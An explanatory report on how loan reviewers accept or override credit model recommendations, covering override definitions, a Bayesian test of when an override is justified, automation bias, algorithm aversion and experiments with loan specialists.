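# Human Overrides of Credit Model Recommendations: Deference, Disagreement and What They Show About Decision Quality

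## How does a model's recommendation become a loan decision, and what counts as an override?

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate, from recorded facts about a loan applicant, how likely the applicant is to repay. Statisticians had built the first such models by the late 1940s, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Lenders now use them for credit cards, car loans, mortgages and business loans. The output is a recommendation to approve or reject the application, or to give it a certain grade, amount, price or term. For some products, a computer carries out the recommendation without human review. For others, a reviewer such as a loan officer, underwriter or credit manager can accept the recommendation or decide differently. An override is a final decision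 that differs from the model's recommendation.

Overrides are the most visible sign of human judgement in a largely automated process, but they do not show all of it. People also shape a loan decision before the model runs and after the loan is approved or rejected.

### From application to recommendation

Take an invented applicant, a nurse on parental leave who asks a bank for a personal loan. The bank records her income, her debts and her time in her present job, and buys her repayment history from a credit bureau. A scorecard, the classic form of credit model, gives points for each of these facts and adds them up. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examiners of credit card lenders, explains where the points come from. A modeller draws a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well,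 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned down, and looks for the characteristics that best separate good from bad. (For the 750, the modeller has to guess how they would have repaid.)

Suppose the nurse scores 640. By itself, that score only ranks her above riskier applicants and below safer ones. To turn it into a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that she fails to repay within a set period, the bank must check what share of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. This step, called calibration, can go wrong even when the ranking is correct. The FDIC chapter describes a bureau chart that predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score while the bank is seeing five in 20.

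A model's discriminatory power is how well it ranks borrowers by risk, which is separate from whether its PDs are accurate. Given a random pair of borrowers, one who will default and one who will repay, a model with high discriminatory power nearly always gives the better score to the one who will repay. Analysts often report this as an accuracy ratio, where 0 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. A ratio of 0.5 means that the better borrower gets the better score in 75% of such pairs. The OCC's 1997 guidance shows how PDs can change while the ranking stays equally good. At a score of 200, a model's original sample had 60 good accounts for every bad one. In a later population the figure might be 30 to one, with the same proportional drop at every other score. The PD would then have roughly doubled, but the model would rank borrowers as well as before. A reviewer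 who turns down more applicants at every score might be right about such a shift without being any better than the model at ranking applicants.

The bank then needs a cut-off, the score or PD at which the recommendation changes from approve to reject. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default costs it L, a loan with default probability p breaks even when (1 − p)G = pL, which gives p = G/(G + L). With a gain of $500 and a loss of $4,500, the break-even PD is 10%. In practice, managers also weigh marketing and service costs, and a bank that wants to grow may knowingly accept more risk. Suppose this bank sets its cut-off at the break-even point and a score of 640 corresponds to a PD of 12%. The model's recommendation for the nurse is to reject, since such a loan loses $100 on average.

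### Where people enter

The next step depends on the product. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, draws on interviews with people who work in German consumer lending and describes a traffic-light system. The bank's own model takes in a bureau score, calculates the default risk and shows a colour. Green means approval and red means rejection, and either result is normally final. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the applicant's finances and makes the decision.

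At an earlier stage, front-desk staff take the application, help the customer avoid mistakes in the form and can see the score, but they have no authority over a clear green or red. However, one adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave for whom a mortgage had seemed out of the question, until a caseworker said the situation was understandable and told the adviser to process it by hand. So a person can sometimes take a case out of automatic processing, and whether that happens may depend on which caseworker answers. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same project, argues for this reason that the "human in the loop" is usually several people at different stages, including those who build and revise the system.

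The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021) describes how American lenders sort applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Most unsecured loans fall into the automatic groups, while a member of staff generally reviews the recommended ones. Overrides are easier to identify and count here than in the German scheme, because a reviewer can clearly disagree with a recommended decline, but a yellow light recommends neither outcome.

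Larger and more complicated loans involve more human work. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, found in *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) that some banks had fully automated their instalment loans, while staff still checked the data and the collateral value for every building loan, even when the customer had an answer within minutes. For corporate loans above a certain size, German rules require a second vote and human involvement. The models are often simple. BaFin reported that machine learning was spreading, but it counts logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, as machine learning and named it as typical of what banks use. Two years later, HIIG found mostly fixed if-then rules.

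In corporate lending, the reviewer usually checks a risk rating and can change it. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examines 37,449 ratings that a large American commercial bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard proposed a rating from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky). A manager then read the file and set the final rating, which the bank used in deciding whether to lend. Bankers call changing the proposed rating "notching". Managers left 20,526 ratings unchanged (55%), moved 10,576 towards riskier (28%) and moved 6,347 towards safer (17%). Most changes were small, but managers moved a few firms from 7 to 13.

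The 45% figure counts changes to the model's proposed grades, not reversals of loan decisions. Moving a firm from grade 9 to 10 is an override, but the firm may well get its loan either way. Override figures from corporate grading and consumer approvals measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

### Hard and soft information

The usual explanation of what a manager can add to a scorecard distinguishes hard information from soft. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) defines hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally, with content that does not depend on who collected it. An account balance is an example. Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression after an hour's interview that the owner of a firm is hiding something, is difficult to code in this way.

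The line between hard and soft information is less clear than the definitions suggest. The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied recorded seven qualitative variables about its borrowers, including a letter grade for how the firm's management had responded to past trouble. The grade is as easy to store and send as hard information, but it has the weakness of soft information because it still depends on the person who chose it.

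Harding and Vasconcelos also trained algorithms to imitate the managers. The best, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), reproduced the final rating in 95.9% of cases. Adding the qualitative and categorical variables to the scorecard rating and the financial figures improved its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. This makes it doubtful that soft information, at least the recorded kind, explains most of the notching. The result doesn't show that managers add nothing, because the test measured agreement with them, not whether borrowers defaulted. The 95.9% may also be inflated, because customers had more than eight ratings each on average and the same firm could appear in both the training and test data.

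### What counts as an override

In approve-or-reject decisions, an override is low-side if the lender approves an applicant whom the model would reject, and high-side if the lender rejects one whom the model would approve. The names refer to the side of the cut-off on which the score lies. If the analyst lends to the nurse despite her score of 640, that is a low-side override.

The OCC's 1997 guidance sorted overrides by reason into policy, informational and intuitive. A policy override follows from a special rule, such as declining anyone with a recent bankruptcy whatever their score. No reviewer has weighed the individual case, so these decisions provide no evidence about a reviewer's judgement and should be counted separately. An informational override rests on a fact outside the model, such as large deposits at the same bank. An intuitive override rests on what the OCC called "gut feeling".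 The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026 through its *Model Risk Management* (2026), so the classification no longer has official standing, but it is still useful for sorting overrides.

Three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with overrides of this sort.

A policy exception is a departure from the lender's written rules, and it can happen even when the reviewer and the model agree. If a bank requires two years in the same job and a reviewer approves a high-scoring applicant with 18 months, the reviewer has followed the model's recommendation but broken policy. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article by the compliance firm Asurity, treats overrides, meaning departures from the result of the lender's algorithm, as one type of exception.

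Changes to loan terms are harder to classify. A reviewer who changes a price or amount the model proposed has overridden that proposal, and Asurity counts this as an override. But the standard low-side and high-side override rates cover only approvals and rejections. Suppose the model rejects a request for $20,000 and the reviewer offers $12,000. The model never assessed a $12,000 loan and might have approved one. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* lists such counteroffers separately from overrides, which seems safer.

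Altered inputs are the most troublesome because they leave no record of an override. Managers at the bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study could replace figures in a firm's balance sheet, for example with the bank's own valuation of its property, and the scorecard then used the new figures to calculate its rating. The researchers could not observe these changes. In the nurse's case, an analyst might enter her normal salary in place of her parental benefit. Her score then rises above the cut-off, the model recommends approval, and the analyst accepts. The bank's records show agreement with the model, even though the analyst has made the same judgement, for the same reason, as in an override.

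Yellow-light cases raise a similar problem. Some banks send every applicant who scores between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and leave those cases out of their override statistics. The OCC objected to this in 1997 and recommended measuring against the upper score, so that approving an applicant at 200 would count as a low-side override. The objection was reasonable, because otherwise a bank can lower its override rate just by widening the band, even if its analysts depart from the score as often as before.

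### A lender with 10,000 applications

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications and has a break-even PD of 10%. Its model recommends approving 6,000 and rejecting 4,000. Every recommendation goes to a reviewer who is free to change it, and reviewers change 520.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 5,880 | 120 | 6,000 |
| Model rejects | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
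| Total | 6,280 | 3,720 | 10,000 |

The OCC's retail lending handbook divides low-side overrides by all applicants below the cut-off, which gives 400/4,000, or 10%. It divides high-side overrides by all applicants at or above the cut-off, which gives 120/6,000, or 2%. The overall override rate is 520/10,000, or 5.2%.

The override rate depends on the denominator. The 400 low-side approvals are 10% of the applicants the model would reject but 6.4% of the loans the lender makes. If the lender had settled 7,000 clear cases automatically and sent only 3,000 to reviewers, the same 520 overrides would be 17.3% of the recommendations that reviewers could have changed.

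The break-even PD gives a first financial test of the overrides. If all the loans are the same size and have the same gain and loss as the nurse's loan, the 400 low-side approvals make money as a group when fewer than 40 default, and the 120 high-side rejections save money when more than 12 of those applicants would have defaulted.

### What an override can express

The FDIC chapter describes an override of the cut-off as bringing information into the decision that the scoring system does not consider. This is the favourable case for overrides, and the Boston Fed has argued for it in mortgage lending, where an applicant's idiosyncratic circumstances can greatly affect risk but fit no scoring model. For example, the nurse's file shows a low income, but the analyst has a letter from the hospital confirming that she returns to full pay in three months. If people in that position default 8% of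 the time, the loan that appeared to lose $100 on average would instead make $100 on average.

A reviewer may also override the model to pursue a different goal. The scorecard estimates the risk of default, but a bank may have other aims, such as supporting minority-owned businesses, which Harding and Vasconcelos mention. Züger and colleagues define a good credit decision as at least profitable, low in defaults and lawful, and add that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may apply. A reviewer who approves a loan at a PD of 12% to serve one of these aims may fully agree with the model's risk estimate. The goal may also be the reviewer's own, such as a sales target, which the bank never meant to put ahead of repayment.

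An override can also be an error. The analyst might misread a bank statement, trust an applicant who was pleasant in an interview, or mark one down for a missed payment that the score already includes. Algorithm aversion, the habit of giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, produces such errors. Automation bias leads analysts to accept recommendations they should have overridden. A single loan's outcome seldom reveals the mistake. If the nurse's letter is forged and her PD really is 12%, she still has an 88% chance of repaying, and if she does, the analyst will remember the override as correct.

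## When should a reviewer follow the model, and why do people depart from that?

An analyst who approves the nurse because of the hospital's letter is judging that applicants with her score and such a letter have a low enough probability of default to be worth lending to. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to check that judgement and to assess whether people follow a model too much or too little.

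### How strong the evidence must be

The rule is simplest in odds. A PD of p is the same as odds of default of p/(1 − p), so a PD of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Starting from the model's odds, the reviewer adds private evidence, meaning anything relevant that the model did not use:

odds of default after the evidence = model's odds × likelihood ratio

Among applicants with the same score, the likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is in those who default divided by how common it is in those who repay. The reviewer should multiply the model's odds of default by this ratio, and override the model if the new odds are on the other side of the break-even odds.

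Suppose the break-even PD is 10% and the model gives an applicant a PD of 15%. The odds of default are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and to justify approval the reviewer has to bring them down to 0.111, the odds at break-even. That takes evidence about 1.6 times as common among repayers as among defaulters. If the model's PD is 40%, the odds are 0.667 and the evidence must be six times as common among repayers.

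| Model's PD | Recommendation | Evidence that would justify an override |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | 5.4 times as common among defaulters |
| 5% | Approve | 2.1 times as common among defaulters |
| 8% | Approve | 1.3 times as common among defaulters |
| 12% | Reject | 1.2 times as common among repayers |
| 15% | Reject | 1.6 times as common among repayers |
| 20% | Reject | 2.3 times as common among repayers |
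| 40% | Reject | 6 times as common among repayers |

The nurse's letter lowered her PD from 12% to 8%, so it was evidence of strength 1.57. The override needed only 1.2, so it was sound. The same letter would lower a PD of 15% to 10.1%, just above break-even. It would lower a PD of 40% to about 30%, where a loan loses about $1,000 on average.

Evidence of strength six is hard to find. Even if every repayer could produce it, no more than one defaulter in six could, so it has to be something that bad borrowers usually can't show, unlike a friendly reference. Most of what a reviewer finds in a file or an interview is probably much weaker, strong enough to change a decision at 12% but not at 40%. Sound overrides should therefore become rarer further from the cut-off.

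This conclusion assumes that strong evidence is rare, but reviewers sometimes have it. If a clerk left a zero off the applicant's income, the score is based on the wrong income, and the reviewer may be right to override even a very bad one. A forged payslip can justify rejecting an applicant with an excellent score. A few overrides far from the cutoff are therefore normal. If there are many, the reviewers either have unusually good information or overrate what they have. The calculation also assumes that the model's PDs are accurate. If they have drifted, the reviewer should correct the PD before adding any private evidence.

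### Counting evidence only once

Suppose an applicant has missed a loan payment, and missed payments are three times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay. The model's PD of 6% already reflects the missed payment, and the model recommends approval. The reviewer sees the missed payment in the file and marks the applicant down for it. In effect, the reviewer multiplies the odds by three a second time, which raises the PD to 16%, and turns down a loan that would have earned the bank $200 on average. The missed payment is relevant, but its likelihood ratio is 1 once the model has used it.

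Partial overlap is harder to spot. A reference that praises an applicant's care with money mostly repeats what a clean repayment history already shows, so it deserves some weight, but much less than it would without that history.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyzed what happens when people treat overlapping information as independent. In their mathematical model, advice helps only if the information it adds improves decisions more than people's errors in using it harm them. Advice helps when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse than no advice. When overlap is high, it is better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. Credit reviewers may well be in the high-overlap region, since they and the model use much the same application and bureau file. Harding and Vasconcelos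 successfully imitated bank managers from recorded data, which also suggests high overlap.

An experiment with radiologists found double counting among professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because predictions made with high confidence improved diagnoses while uncertain ones made them worse. The clinical history did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful private evidence but had trouble combining it with the AI's predictions.

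To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's revised probability with the one Bayes' rule would give. Two errors fitted the data best. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated its prediction as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Someone who only underweights good advice still does at least as well as without it, because their estimate moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Treating the two as independent counts the shared evidence twice, which can move the estimate too far or even in the wrong direction.

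As one remedy, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A lender could do the same by asking analysts to name the fact missing from the score and estimate its effect, rather than reassess the whole application.

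### Following the model too readily

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or trusting its lack of a warning, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an analyst rejects the nurse because her score is 640, despite having a letter that should change the decision. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, as when an analyst approves a high-scoring applicant without noticing that the payslip and bank statement show different employers.

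Researchers first studied both errors in settings such as aviation, with systems much simpler than today's AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adds expertise, knowledge of AI and the system's explanations as influences. A rate of automation bias measured in one workplace is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate in another.

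Measuring automation bias takes some care, because an analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of this bias in pathology, describes accounting for this by recording people's judgements before they see the advice, then counting the cases where wrong advice changes a correct judgement to an incorrect one.

Complacency is a lapse in checking. If the model is usually right, an analyst who opens every file finds little to correct and starts to pay attention to other things. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the early experiments, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It treated complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately,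 as related problems of attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites evidence that automation bias also occurs in people with a single task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify.

Analysts can reasonably skip some checks. Suppose a full check takes $20 of an analyst's time and catching a wrong recommendation saves the bank $600. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, checking every file costs $20 per file to save an average of $12, so the analyst should check only the doubtful ones. If the model gets worse and one in 20 is wrong, each check saves $30 on average and is worth making. But an analyst who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice the change.

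A reviewer can also anchor on the model's PD, staying too close to it even after checking carefully. Bayes' rule requires the reviewer to start from that PD, so the error is in adjusting it too little. If the model's PD is 20%, evidence three times as common among repayers should lower it to 7.7%. A reviewer who lowers it only to 12% rejects a good loan, despite noticing the right fact and understanding that it lowers the risk. Two studies cited in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) found that people stick more closely to a recommendation when they see it before, rather than after, forming a provisional judgement.

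### Giving the model too little weight

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of the opposite error. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others saw their own forecasts alongside the results, both sets of forecasts, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

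A loan reviewer's experience could easily produce this reaction. Reviewers see defaults on loans that the model recommended, but they don't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. Many of the defaults would be expected even if the model were accurate. If it gives 20 borrowers a PD of 5% each, one of them should default on average, so that default is only weak evidence against the model.

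Participants in these experiments who had not seen the model make errors chose it more often than they chose themselves. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later writers often wrongly cited the experiments as proof that people generally distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues also asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guesses. Participants who believed that an algorithm had produced the estimate moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed that it came from other people.

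That result is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, despite appearances, because the two papers make different comparisons. The estimate of 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 people and was one pound off the true weight, so a participant who wanted to be accurate should have moved much more than halfway toward it. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than they gave other people but less than its accuracy warranted, so they also showed algorithm aversion.

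Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security professionals relied on the advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Loan officers are more like those professionals than like people guessing weights from photographs, so they may also discount algorithmic advice, but that would need to be tested.

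More recent work treats aversion and appreciation as responses to circumstances. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises the research as showing that attitudes to algorithms vary widely with context. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several causes of aversion, including low tolerance for algorithms' mistakes and the belief that they ignore individual circumstances. In lending, that belief is sometimes correct, and an analyst who distrusts the nurse's score because the model has no information about parental leave is not showing aversion.

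Reviewers may depart from the model more because they overrate their own information than because they distrust the model. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found this pattern among people who underused AI predictions in fact-checking. If it also holds in credit, telling reviewers how accurate the model is will help less than showing them how often their own judgements have been wrong.

### The same weight for every case

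People can make both errors at once by always compromising between their own judgment and the model's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving it the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

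The same habit would cause errors in lending. Suppose an analyst always takes the midpoint between the model's PD and a personal estimate. For one applicant, the model's PD is 12% and the analyst guesses 6% without any extra information. The midpoint is 9%, so the analyst approves a loan that should have been rejected. The second applicant is a shopkeeper with a model PD of 6%, but the analyst has learned that the landlord is ending the shop's lease, which puts the true PD at 13%. The midpoint is 9.5%, and the analyst wrongly approves this loan too. The analyst should have ignored the personal guess about the first applicant and relied fully on the news about the lease for the second. It is easy to miss that the analyst neglected useful information, because taking the midpoint appears balanced.

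In the demand experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut prediction error by 25%. A further change, which encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, cut error by 34%.

A reviewer's private information also has to help predict the outcome. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges who receive risk scores for defendants. They distinguish facts unavailable to the algorithm from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. In one study they describe, of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, apparently by picking out relevant facts from the case file. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive of misconduct.

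The same review cites several studies in which judges frequently overrode risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of the over-reliance known as automation bias. In the first randomised trial in real courts, with 1,891 cases, judges who received the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive the scores. However, judges are unusually independent and used to defending their own reasoning, while a junior credit analyst whose manager reviews every default works under quite different pressures.

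### When following the model is the safe choice

Those pressures can lead an analyst to defer to the model without making any mistake about probability. The analyst might apply Bayes' rule perfectly and put the nurse's PD at 8%. But if the analyst approves the loan and the nurse defaults, an auditor will find a file marked "approved against score", whereas nobody will ever ask about a rejection.

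McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation-dependent preferences: the recommendation changes what a decision costs the person making it, as well as what that person believes. Their model begins with the ordinary break-even PD, G/(G + L) for a gain G and a loss L, and adds a personal cost B, which the reviewer bears only if a loan approved against the recommendation goes bad. The reviewer's threshold for approving such a loan becomes

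G/(G + L + B)

If G is $500 and L is $4,500, as before, and blame feels as bad to the analyst as losing another $5,000, the analyst's threshold falls from 10% to 5%. The analyst then rejects the nurse at 8%, although the bank would want the loan. To approve an applicant whose model PD is 15%, the analyst needs evidence that is 3.4 times as common among repayers as among defaulters, while the bank would need a ratio of only 1.6. For an applicant with a model PD of 40%, the required ratio rises from 6 to 12.7.

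A similar penalty could discourage high-side overrides, but it would apply only when a rejected applicant would have repaid, which the lender never observes. McLaughlin and Spiess note the same asymmetry in hiring, where a manager faces few repercussions for turning away someone who would have done well. Blame should therefore discourage low-side overrides much more than high-side ones.

The effect doesn't require an auditor. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and what counts as a loss depends on the reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation is the reference point, loss aversion changes the thresholds in the same way as blame. If the analyst gives losses twice the weight of gains, the threshold becomes 5.3% when the model recommends rejection and 18.2% when it recommends approval. The analyst then follows the recommendation for any applicant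 whose PD they put between those figures.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more and make the results worse for the organisation. In some cases, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. The proof assumes that the reviewer and the organisation otherwise agree about how bad each error is, which is often untrue in lending. If a loan officer is paid more for making more loans, the officer may be too willing to approve, and fear of blame could improve decisions by making the officer more cautious.

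Training in probability wouldn't help an analyst whose probability estimates are already right. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations instead. A lender can issue fewer recommendations of the kind people are afraid to defy, or give none in uncertain cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if giving no recommendation carries no penalty, some policy of this kind does at least as well as the model alone or the person alone, whichever is better. The yellow light in German consumer lending works this way because it gives the analyst no recommendation to defy. It removes the fear of blame only if managers don't fault the analyst for approving a yellow case that later defaults.

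## Do loan reviewers defer to model scores too much?

Crosman (2026) reported in June, in the article *Another potential AI problem* in the trade newspaper American Banker, that bank leaders were starting to worry about staff who miss a model's mistakes because it is usually right. Complacency and fear of blame make that worry plausible. In the most detailed experiment with lending professionals, participants gave an accurate score too little weight, but the experiment could not have detected excessive deference, so it doesn't show that the worry is unfounded.

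### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong given the evidence in the file, perhaps because someone mistyped an income. One analyst accepts all 1,000 without opening a file. Another reads every file and corrects 30 of the 50 errors. Their agreement rates are similar, at 100% and 97%, even though the first analyst catches none of the errors and the second catches most of them.

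Researchers can tell these analysts apart by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many each analyst accepts. Lenders can audit their own staff the same way. Researchers can also randomly vary the score shown with the same file. If reviewers approve more often when they see a better score, the score caused the increase, because the applicants are otherwise alike on average.

Researchers can use random variation in scores to measure how much the scores influence reviewers. To judge whether that influence is excessive, they also need a benchmark for how much a sensible reviewer would rely on the scores, because a good score ought to influence a reviewer who has less information than the model uses.

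### Loan specialists who underused an accurate score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had such a benchmark in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience. About a quarter came from an online research panel, and the main results held when these participants were excluded.

Each specialist judged 60 real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. The first ten applications were practice. The specialists saw eight facts about each application: the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three outside credit scores. They estimated the chance of repayment, then approved or rejected the loan, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Approving a bad loan cost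 them the same as rejecting a good one, so the break-even PD was 50%, compared with 10% at the nurse's bank.

The researchers trained an AI model on about 300,000 Home Credit applicants. Its accuracy ratio was 0.58. The model had access to everything the specialists saw, as stated in the instructions. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
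|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the AI's exact repayment probability | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

Without the model, the specialists were barely more accurate than a rule of approving every applicant, which would have been correct 66% of the time. Seeing the model's exact probability raised their accuracy by two percentage points, which could be chance. Seeing only whether the probability was above 50% raised accuracy by another four points, or about three after adjusting for which applications each person saw. It also saved about three seconds per application. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom the specialists would otherwise have rejected.

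However, a specialist who ignored the application and approved whenever the AI's probability was above 50% would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists' own readings added no useful information to the AI's probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong checked this by recording, in most cases, what the specialists thought before seeing the AI's signal. The specialists still gave their own readings considerable weight. They generally approved when their final estimate was above 50% and rejected when it was below, so their mistakes came from their estimates, not from using the wrong cut-off.

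This is good evidence that experienced lending staff can discount algorithmic advice, as Logg and colleagues' national security professionals did. It can't show whether staff also defer too much, because copying the AI was the best policy in this case. In a bank, a reviewer may have a hospital's letter or know that a shop is losing its lease, and would waste that useful information by copying the model.

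The experiment also removed most of the pressure to defer, since no manager or auditor reviewed the decisions. The same people might follow a model more closely at work.

Showing the AI's signal before the application instead of after it made no systematic difference to decisions, although earlier studies that McLaughlin and Spiess cite did find a difference. This was a fairly weak test of anchoring, because the signal came first in only about one case in ten.

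### Why a less detailed signal helped

Surprisingly, people can decide better with less information. Suppose a specialist always averages their own estimate with the AI's. If the specialist's estimate for an applicant is 42% and the AI's is 54%, the average is 48%, so the specialist rejects a loan that should be approved.

Now suppose the specialist learns only that the AI's figure is above 50%. Such figures average, say, 80%, so the specialist averages 80% with 42%, gets 61%, and approves. The coarser message groups a marginal applicant with much safer ones, which makes up for the specialist's habit of giving the AI too little weight.

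The same grouping causes other mistakes. If the specialist's estimate is 15% and the AI's exact figure is 95%, the average is 55% and the specialist correctly approves. If the specialist sees only "above 50%", the average is 47.5% and the specialist wrongly rejects. In the experiment, grouping helped overall because it corrected more decisions than it spoiled. Specialists typically followed the 50% signal when their own estimates were between about 40% and 90%, and tended to override it outside that range.

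The choice of cut-off was essential, as signals based on 30% and 70% worked no better than having no AI. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying should be approved in this task, but a message that the figure is "below 70%" encourages rejection.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a reviewer who combines evidence perfectly should receive the exact probability. For anyone else, under mild assumptions, a designer who knew the reviewer's own estimate could always improve the decision with a suitable signal that has only two values. Designers don't usually know that estimate and must choose one cut-off for everyone. The best cut-off is then roughly the point where the AI alone would switch from rejecting to approving. This holds if small changes in the cut-off don't greatly change who follows the signal, and if the cases where people follow it resemble the others.

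This advice conflicts with McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold recommendations in uncertain cases. A yes-or-no signal is firm even when the applicant is close to the cut-off, which helps reviewers who give the model too little weight, but those who follow it out of fear need a weaker signal or none in such cases. A lender therefore has to find out whether its reviewers underweight the model or defer to it too much before it redesigns the screen.

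Coarsening does not always help people who underuse AI, either. In a fact-checking task with online participants, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found it no better than showing the full prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the two papers rest on different assumptions about how people combine evidence, and their participants also differed in experience. Nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results.

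### Which specialists benefited

The gain varied widely between groups. With the 50% signal, men were 9.5 percentage points more accurate than with no AI, while women were 2.6 points more accurate. Men and women had performed equally well without AI, which suggests that the men were more willing to use it. The less experienced specialists started eight points behind the more experienced ones and closed about half the gap. People who thought they had little private information gained 7.4 points, compared with 4.2 for those who thought they had more.

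That last result fits Agarwal and Moehring's finding that people underuse AI because they overrate what they know. The other results need more caution because the researchers compared many subgroups in a sample of 149, so some differences may be due to chance.

At the end, 69 specialists chose to get the exact probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI help. Many also preferred a cut-off above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this may be because loan staff are trained to look for clearly good applicants.

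The researchers then used each person's decisions to predict which signal would suit them best. Their statistical model kept 55% of specialists on the 50% signal, moved 30% to the 70% signal and moved 15% to the 30% signal. It predicted a further gain of 2.5 points. This gain is simulated, and individual habits are hard to measure from only ten decisions per person in each condition.

Hoong and Dreyfuss designed a second trial, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), to test the prediction on new decisions. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists and observe each under five conditions, then give half a personal cut-off, a quarter the general 50% cut-off, and a quarter one of the signals that had worked best on average in the first stage. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. Hoong and Dreyfuss were also planning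 experiments in which reviewers have information that the AI lacks, such as an interview. Those would be more useful for judging deference, because copying the AI could then be a mistake.

### Committees that worked harder before the score arrived

A score can change lending decisions without anyone deferring to it. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) ran a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that used soft information to lend to small businesses, with committees of the bank's staff deciding on real applications. Introducing credit scores made the committees more productive, reduced managers' involvement in approvals and made lending more profitable.

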